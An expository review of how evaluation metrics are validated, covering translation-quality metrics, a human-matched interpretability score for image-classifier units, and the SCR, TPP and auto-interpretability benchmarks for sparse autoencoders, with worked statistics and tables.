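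Checking whether a metric ranks human translations above machine ones is not a safe way to validate it, because the human translations may not be better. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that its metric gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3, but translations that people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The metric may score a human style of translation too low, or the translations written from scratch may have been worse than those of several machines. The paper leaves the question to the human evaluation.

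### Pairs and ties

Researchers used to compare metrics with human scores by Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so one very bad system can dominate the result. Suppose people give five systems scores of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 20, and a metric gives them 83, 82, 81, 80 and 20. The correlation is 0.997, although the metric ranks the four good systems in reverse order.

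*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts how the field moved to pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do. In the example it is only 0.4, because the metric correctly orders only the four pairs that include the bad system. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's coefficient. In 2024, WMT adopted a softer version that uses statistical significance instead of marking each pair right or wrong. This version penalises a metric only slightly for reversing two systems when neither the metric's scores nor the annotators' judgements clearly separate them.

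Ties are a bigger problem for individual translations, since two translations of a sentence may both be free of errors. Suppose people judge the two translations equally good in 30 of 100 pairs. A metric with finely graded scores will hardly ever produce a tie, so it can't get more than about 70 pairs right if ties count. If researchers discard the ties, the same metric can score 100 percent even if it wrongly prefers one translation in each of the other 30 pairs. *PEAR* (2026) had to discard them to compare its metric with an older one that always prefers one translation. Another solution is to treat small differences in score as ties, but researchers must then choose a threshold, preferably on other data.

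### Sentinel metrics

WMT's human judgements are independent of the metrics, but the method for comparing them with metric scores can still be faulty. In 2024, Stefano Perrella and colleagues tested this method with "sentinel" metrics, which receive too little information to judge a translation, such as only the source sentence or only the translation. Sentinels should perform badly, but some did well enough to expose a flaw in the evaluation.

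Suppose people rate three systems' translations of an easy sentence 95, 90 and 92, and of a hard one 60, 50 and 55. A source-only sentinel that recognises hard sentences gives 90 to every translation of the easy sentence and 60 to every translation of the hard one. Its scores have a correlation of 0.985 with the human ratings over all six translations, entirely because one sentence is harder than the other, but they don't show which system translated either sentence better.

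Comparing only translations of the same sentence removes this advantage, because the source-only sentinel then gives every candidate the same score. A sentinel that receives only the translation still has an advantage, because it can detect clumsy writing, and clumsy translations are often inaccurate too. To show that such a sentinel ignores accuracy, researchers need pairs in which the more fluent translation is less accurate. WMT's challenge sets could supply these pairs, since participants write them using examples they expect metrics to score wrongly.

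Sentinel metrics serve as a control when metrics are compared with human judgement, much as random networks do when methods are tested on trained networks. They take almost no effort to include. WMT's 2024 data includes them, though *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) left them out of its analysis of one language pair.

The best metric also depends on what it ranks. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, but that older metrics which use a reference translation did better on individual segments. Averaging over many segments cancels random errors, so a metric can rank systems well and still be unreliable on a single translation.

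### When raters disagree

Human judgements of quality can serve as a reference even though people often disagree. Random disagreement mostly lowers the agreement that even a perfect metric can reach, and researchers can estimate this effect if several people judge the same item. In the 2026 data, however, only 19.2 percent of the combinations of text segment and system have more than one annotation.

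Easier questions also help annotators agree. In *FiRE* (2026), annotators compared two translations at a time on explicit criteria, and six systems gave 15 pairs per sentence. Agreement was strong, which *FiRE* attributes to comparisons being simpler and less ambiguous than absolute scores. Majority vote decided the labels. Annotators declared ties least often when judging overall quality, so the number of usable pairs depends on the question as well as the translations.

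Neither remedy corrects a bias that most raters share. If nearly everyone prefers fluent translations to accurate ones, adding raters will make the wrong order look more certain. Researchers can check for this by including translations with known errors in the set that people rate.

### Units chosen by the metric

Human judgement is also the reference for the image-classifier interpretability score that fell during training, which seemed to show that units become harder to understand. The score estimates how well people can match new images to examples of what activates a unit. Zimmermann and colleagues first compared it with earlier human results for 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 people judging each unit. The correlation across units was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that they estimated was possible given the noise in the human answers.

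They had fitted one parameter of the score to a random 5 percent of these units, so there was little risk of overfitting. But they had the old results while designing the metric, and also used those results to compare three models of visual similarity. They therefore ran a new experiment. In each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they scored all the untested units and picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. Then 236 people did the matching task on these units.

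This is a harder test than fitting old judgements, partly because the predictions came first, so nobody could adjust the metric to fit the answers. The choice of units matters even more. If a metric sometimes gives high scores for irrelevant reasons, a random sample may contain few of the affected units, but the highest-scoring units will include many of them. Suppose half the variance in a score comes from interpretability and half from random error. The highest-scoring units will then tend to have large errors in their favour, and people will find them only about half as far above average as the score predicts.

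The score predicted a success rate of about 0.99 for the easiest units, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the hardest units in the two networks. Guessing gives 0.5. People's actual success rates were close to these predictions. They did significantly better on the easiest units, and significantly worse on the hardest, than earlier participants did on random units. A metric whose high scores mostly came from irrelevant features would probably have failed this test.

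The correlation on the new units was 0.85. These units came only from the two extremes, and leaving out the middling units, which are the hardest to rank, tends to raise a correlation. The result therefore isn't evidence that the metric did better than before, and the old random sample is still the better guide to how well the score orders typical units.

Comparing whole networks would have been a much weaker test than comparing individual units, because averages hid errors on single items, as they did with translation systems. Zimmermann and colleagues tried two older models of visual similarity in the score. These ranked the networks about as well as the preferred model did, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.96 against 0.94. Across individual units, their correlations were only about 0.5 and 0.7, against 0.8 for the preferred model.

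The experiment validates the score as a substitute for people on this task, but the task is narrower than interpretability. It uses the images that activate a unit most and least, so a unit could do well because its extreme images look alike, even if nobody can explain its response to ordinary ones. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that people may begin to design networks for high scores, and that these networks could score well while remaining hard to understand. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the 84 units it tested from each network came from ordinary training. Testing for the problem would require repeating the human experiment on networks trained to raise the score.

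## Sparse-autoencoder benchmarks put to four tests

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) are meant to measure whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps different concepts in different features. Researchers have checked few other metrics against as many references, and the results conflict. In 2024 both scores rose as SAEs trained, but in 2026 both fell under some settings.

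### How the two scores work

SCR automates SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the features that a classifier relies on and deletes those that have nothing to do with its task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned this into a metric. One of their datasets consists of short biographies with labels for profession and gender. The procedure has three steps:

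1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. It can succeed by detecting profession, gender or both.
2. Find the N SAE features that contribute most to a probe for gender.
3. Set those features to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set, which also contains female professors and male nurses.

If the SAE has isolated gender in those N features, the classifier now has to rely on profession and should make fewer mistakes. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

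S_SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base is the classifier's accuracy before the removal, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 70, 85 and 95 percent, the score is 15/25, or 0.6.

To rank the features, the metric computes

I = (d · P)(ā₊ − ā₋)

where d is the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction, P holds the probe's weights, and ā₊ and ā₋ are the feature's average activity on texts with and without the concept. This value is high for a feature that pushes the probe towards the concept and is more active when the concept is present. It is also high for a feature that pushes the probe away from the concept and is less active when the concept is present.

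TPP doesn't need a pair of entangled labels, so it works on any dataset with several classes, such as five professions. It trains one probe per class. For each class i, it removes the N features that contribute most to that class's probe and measures the drop D_ij in the accuracy of the probe for every class j. The score is

S_TPP = mean of D_ij where i = j − mean of D_ij where i ≠ j

If removing the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other four probes' accuracy by 3 points on average, the dentist class contributes 0.22 to the score. An SAE whose features mix dentists with accountants would score lower, because removing those features would reduce the accuracy of both probes.

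Both scores depend heavily on N. If N is too small, part of the concept remains, and if it is too large, features used for other concepts are removed too.

### The first validation

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the scores rise during training. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 200 million tokens and scored six standard and six TopK SAEs after 0, 1, 10, 31 and 100 percent of training. They removed up to 50 features that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had judged to be related to the concepts.

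Both scores rose on average. The SHIFT-based score reached 85 percent of its final value in the first 10 percent of training. TPP reached 80 percent of its final value at the same point for TopK SAEs, and at 31 percent of training for standard ones. Most of the increase had happened by 20 million tokens, and the test has only two checkpoints after that. It therefore shows mainly that both metrics can distinguish an SAE with a little training from an untrained one.

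The judge may have contributed to the rise in TPP. Without it, an untrained standard SAE scored relatively well, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to density, since about 9,000 of its features were active at once in a space with only 2,304 dimensions. A judge would probably find most of those features unrelated to any profession, leaving few to remove and keeping the score low. As training made the features easier to interpret, more would pass the judge's filter, and TPP could rise partly because the metric was removing more of them. The judge seems to have mattered less after the start of training, since TPP scores with and without it correlated at 0.88 across SAEs.

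The 2024 results also showed a clear gap between SAE types, with TopK and a type called JumpReLU ahead of the standard one. But Karvonen and colleagues had increased N until different SAEs received significantly different scores, and had adjusted the training of the biased classifier partly for the same purpose. These choices made a gap likely, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. They described the best choice of N as an open problem and recommended using both metrics only alongside others.

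### A higher score on a random network

A year later, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined SCR and TPP with six other metrics in *SAEBench* and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. They dropped the judge to save money and avoid its biases. They checked SAEs at six points during training, from 0 to 500 million tokens. Many metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that.

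They then compared SAEs on a trained Pythia-1B with SAEs on the same network before training. The trained network's SAEs did much better on SCR and on sparse probing, which tests how well one or a few features can classify texts. The untrained network's SAEs scored higher on TPP.

Karvonen and colleagues caution against taking this as a failure of TPP. TPP measures changes in probe accuracy within one model, and probes on the random network start from a lower accuracy, so the two scores may not be comparable. The warning is fair, but the lower starting accuracy doesn't obviously explain the direction of the result. In the sparse probing tasks, probes on the full activations reached 94 percent on the trained network and 84 percent on the random one. If TPP's probes started at similar levels, those on the random network had less accuracy to lose, which should have lowered its score. But a probe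 that classifies many texts correctly by only a small margin may misclassify them after a small disturbance.

The random network's SAEs may also have received an accurate score. Random layers still preserve information about which words a text contains, and words such as "dental" identify a profession quite well. If an SAE had one feature for each such word, removing its dentist features could leave the accountant probe's accuracy largely unchanged. TPP would then be measuring separation correctly, but the separation would be between words rather than anything the network had learned. Checking the probes' starting accuracies and examining the removed features would help to decide between these explanations.

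### Scoring the same SAE again

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations. He first measured reseed noise, the spread in scores when the same evaluation is run on the same SAE with different random seeds. Any spread must come from the metric, because the SAE doesn't change.

He ran each evaluation five times on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and worked out how large a difference between two SAEs must be before one run of each can reveal it. Suppose two SAEs deserve the same score and each run adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two scores then has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², and a standard deviation of √2 σ. If σ were known, 95 percent of differences would lie within 1.96 × √2 σ, or 2.77σ. But five runs give only an estimate, s. With four degrees of freedom, the t distribution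 replaces 1.96 with 2.776, so the minimum reliable difference is

2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The table applies this to several metrics. The sae-probes metric is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretability, 1,000 features | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
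| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 10 features removed, TPP's minimum reliable difference is larger than its score, so a single run could not show that this SAE was better than one whose true score was zero. By contrast, a gap of 0.01 on sae-probes would be just large enough to be reliable.

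By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs of each SAE reduces the minimum difference to about 2.3s, and averaging five reduces it to about 1.5s. (The audit gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula.) Five runs would reduce TPP's minimum difference at 10 features to 0.015, which is still more than half the score.

These thresholds don't transfer well to other SAEs. Chanin says the standard deviation varies up to about twofold between the four SAEs he reseeded, but his tables show a wider range for some metrics. For TPP with 10 features removed, the standard deviation ranges from 0.003 on the SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama to 0.015 on a smaller Gemma SAE. Someone comparing new SAEs should therefore reseed them instead of using the published thresholds.

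### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and saved 28 checkpoints of each one. Two were BatchTopK SAEs and two were Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested sets of features so that the first 2,048, the first 8,192 and all 32,768 must each reconstruct the activations. In both types, k is the average number of features active at once. He fitted a straight line to the scores after the first 100 million tokens. These are the slopes for TPP, in score units per billion tokens:

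| SAE | 10 removed | 20 removed | 50 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, k = 50 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, k = 100 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, k = 50 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, k = 100 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

TPP rose on all four SAEs with 10 features removed, but fell on all four with 50 or more removed. SCR fell on all four with 500 removed. With 10 removed, it fell on both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The larger of these two declines was about 0.09 over the fitted period, roughly three times the minimum reliable difference for SCR in the table of reseed noise, so it would probably still appear if the evaluation were rerun.

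Chanin's data show that an SAE can score worse after training on 1.5 billion tokens than after a few hundred million. He concludes that these declines imply an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but his data don't show this because he left the untrained checkpoint out of the analysis.

The declines at 500 removed features are also less damaging to published comparisons than those at 10. SAEBench's main results use 20. SAEBench also already reported that the patterns between SAE types, consistent from 5 to 50, broke down at 500, which is too many features for a person to inspect. SCR's decline on BatchTopK SAEs is more serious because it also appears at 20.

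Whether a declining score is wrong depends on whether the construct really increased. SAEs get better at reconstruction as they train, but they may get worse at isolating concepts. *SAEBench* describes one way this could happen, called feature absorption. An SAE can activate fewer features if its "pig" feature also represents "mammal" whenever a pig appears, so the "mammal" feature stops activating on pigs. If absorption increases with training, gender could spread over more features, and removing 10 of them would remove less of it. The nested sets in Matryoshka SAEs are meant to preserve general concepts, which would fit the fact that their SCR scores do not decline when 10 features are removed. The explanation works less well when 500 features are removed, because those should include most of the features that gender has spread over.

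### Why the two training tests disagree

The 2024 and 2026 tests on Gemma-2-2B differed in several ways at once:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | 200 million tokens | 1.5 billion tokens |
| Checkpoints | 5, of which 3 fall in the first 10 percent | 28, with a trend fitted from 100 million tokens |
| Features removed | Up to 50, after a judge's filter | Fixed numbers from 2 to 500, with no filter |
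| SAE types | Standard and TopK | BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
| Layer of the model | 19 | 12 |

The difference in length could account for most of the reversal. Scores rose steeply early in the 2024 test, and the 2026 slopes begin after such a rise would have ended. Both results would be correct if scores first rise and then slowly fall. The 2024 test could hardly have detected the fall. Its last two checkpoints were at 62 and 200 million tokens. Even at the fastest decline Chanin measured for TPP with 50 features removed, 0.048 per billion tokens, the score would have dropped by less than 0.007 between them, well below the minimum reliable difference of 0.083 for that setting.

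The number of features removed must also matter, since TPP rose with 10 removed and fell with 50 removed on the same SAEs. But it can't fully explain the TPP results, because TPP still rose in the 2024 test, which removed up to 50. The judge may have reduced that number considerably, though, and neither paper compares filtered and unfiltered scores over a long run.

The SAE type seems to matter for SCR, which fell with 10 features removed on the BatchTopK SAEs but not on the Matryoshka ones. This doesn't explain why the 2024 scores rose, because that test included TopK SAEs, which work much like BatchTopK ones. The layer could matter too, but no experiment has varied it alone. Chanin has published his checkpoints, so a researcher could run the 2024 procedure on them, with and without the judge, to find out which differences produce the reversal.

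### A dictionary with a known answer

Unlike training progress, artificial data can show whether SCR declined because concepts became less separate or because the metric is faulty, since the true features are known. Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which generates activations from 16,384 known directions, some arranged in hierarchies. He trained 35 SAEs on these activations, covering five types at seven sparsity levels. Each SAE had 4,096 features, which he assumed would roughly match the 4,096 most common true features.

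He measured true quality in two ways. The direction match pairs each SAE feature with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities. The firing match measures how accurately each SAE feature is active when its true counterpart is (the F1 score). He then built artificial versions of the benchmark tasks. For SCR, for instance, one true feature plays the part of profession and another the part of gender. These are Spearman correlations between the benchmark scores and true quality:

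| Metric | Direction match | Firing match |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 16 features, single true features | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing with 16 features, combinations of true features | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| SCR, 10 removed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 100 removed | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 removed | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| TPP, 10 removed, rare features the SAEs should lack | +0.42 | −0.03 |

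SCR did better with 10 features removed than sparse probing did on single features. Chanin still rejects SCR, partly because a metric of separation should not rank a perfect SAE below trained ones. He constructed a perfect SAE from the true directions and activations, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The design of the task may explain both this ranking and the reversal at 500. In the artificial tasks, the unwanted concept consists of one or two true features. A perfect SAE therefore needs only one or two removals, so at least eight of the ten are unnecessary, and some may remove information the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten features would lose nothing extra. If this is right, SCR penalises good SAEs whenever N exceeds the number of features a concept occupies. Real concepts such as gender probably occupy more than two, so the reversal might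 begin at a higher N in a language model. Choosing N separately for each concept might fix the problem.

TPP's results look worse. With 10 features removed, TPP scores were unrelated to the direction match and tended to be lower for SAEs whose features fired more accurately. The scores also tracked quality more closely on features the SAEs were supposed to lack than on features they should have learned.

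One explanation is that TPP gives denser SAEs higher scores. The untrained SAE that did well in 2024 had thousands of active features, and *SAEBench* reports that TPP favours SAEs with more than 400 features active at once, far above the usual range. In the artificial data, the firing match fell as density increased for four of the five SAE types, so a metric that followed density would be negatively related to the match. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but the 35 SAEs include five types at each sparsity level, so TPP could be correlated with true quality within each level, as Jiang and colleagues did for their measures of generalisation. This would remove most of the influence of density. Density would still not explain TPP's decline during training, since k stayed fixed.

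Chanin also repeated the test on three variants of the artificial data. SCR's correlation with the direction match ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, which he considers too wide for sampling noise to explain. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, so a handful of swapped pairs can lower a correlation from 0.90 to about zero. The range is a reason for caution, but not strong evidence that SCR's validity depends on the variant.

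### Damaged copies

The ranking of the metrics changes again when the reference is a deliberately damaged SAE. Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and made two worse versions. In one he shuffled the decoder, so that each feature fired as before but added another feature's direction to the reconstruction. In the other he randomised the weights and adjusted the threshold to keep the same number of active features.

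| Metric | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

SCR detects the shuffle, but sparse probing and auto-interpretability can't because they don't use the decoder. A researcher who had only this test would choose SCR over sae-probes, even though Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable metric overall.

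He also counts TPP as passing, but the evidence is weak. He ran each version three times, and the intact SAE's TPP score has a margin of 0.029. If that is a standard deviation, his formula for three runs gives a minimum reliable difference of about 0.066, which is larger than the observed drop of 0.042. SCR's drop of 0.210 is much larger than its noise.

The random version of the SAE had learned nothing but still scored 0.745 on sae-probes, so most of the intact SAE's 0.881 doesn't reflect learning. On the artificial data, sparse probing barely distinguished between SAEs. Its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost all of them, although their direction matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

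### Telling similar SAEs apart

Damaged and intact SAEs differ far more than the SAEs that researchers usually compare. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sets the training used at each step, from one to four. He trained each variant with three seeds, for 300 million tokens, and scored nine checkpoints of every run. For each of 34 scores, he calculated

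share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

where the three terms are the variance between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run. In simulations with purely random scores, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials. Seven of the 34 scores exceeded it: three measures of reconstruction, the fraction of features that ever fire, sae-probes with one and with five features, and the causal editing score. SCR and TPP with 10 features removed had shares of 0.09 and 0.10.

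The threshold of 0.20 is too low for some metrics. The simulation treated all 108 scores as independent, but checkpoints from the same run share the effect of its seed. If only the seeds mattered, the average of three runs would still vary between variants, with a third of the variance of single runs. The variants' share would be about (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 0.25 by chance. This affects the causal editing score, whose shares were 0.25 for variants and 0.26 for seeds. A standard analysis of variance on the 12 runs gives it an F statistic below 3, while significance requires about 4.1. Both sae-probes scores pass this stricter test comfortably.

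This test also has no reference ordering. Nobody knows which of the four variants is best, or whether they differ in quality at all, so a metric that can't separate them may be right. Consistency across seeds doesn't show that a ranking is correct, either. TPP with 500 features removed ranked the variants in nearly the same order for every seed, with an average correlation of 0.87, but it is one of the settings in which TPP falls during training. Even so, when someone reports that a small change to an SAE raised its SCR or TPP score in one training run, another seed could easily have favoured a different variant.

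### Repeating auto-interpretability scores

Auto-interpretability looked dependable in Chanin's reseeding, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026). They scored features from SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied four parts of the procedure: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description.

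They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and anything below 0.5 is treated as poor. The table shows the results for Pythia. In simulation, a model predicts how strongly a feature responds to each token. In detection, it predicts which texts activate the feature.

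| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Drawing new examples from the same texts removed almost all agreement about which features were easy to simulate. Changing the collection of texts had a similar effect, although some of that disagreement may be genuine, since a feature for legal terms could be clear in court documents and obscure in computer code. Fuzzing, the score on which transcoders beat SAEs in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, was unreliable even when only the wording changed. The descriptions stayed similar in meaning while their scores changed, so comparing the descriptions didn't reveal the problem.

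The two studies are compatible because Chanin measured the average over 1,000 features, while van der Ben and colleagues measured single features. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 features repeatedly, the average had a standard deviation of 0.002. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for one feature is 0.002 × √1,000, or about 0.06. Averaging cancels most of the error from random draws, but not the effect of the text collection, which can shift every feature's score in the same direction. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections.

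Van der Ben and colleagues also divided the total variance among its sources. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59 percent and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. They conclude that scores may reflect the procedure more than the SAE. This is a serious concern when comparing papers that use different texts or models, but the percentages overstate the problem for comparisons within one study. When two groups of equal size have means d standard deviations apart, the difference accounts for d²/(d² + 4) of the variance. The largest gap they found between SAE types was 0.44 standard deviations, which accounts for under 5 percent. But with 250 features in each group, the standard error of that gap is about 0.09, so the gap would be easy to distinguish from chance.

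The instability matters most to people who use the score to choose features for closer study or for steering. If two draws ranked 250 features independently, their top tens would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and a fourth score called purity, the actual overlap was close to or below this chance level. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the draw and reporting the intraclass correlation before interpreting any scores. They tested only one scoring model and one layer of each language model, so the figures may differ for other models and layers, but repeating the draw is easy enough to do for every new SAE.
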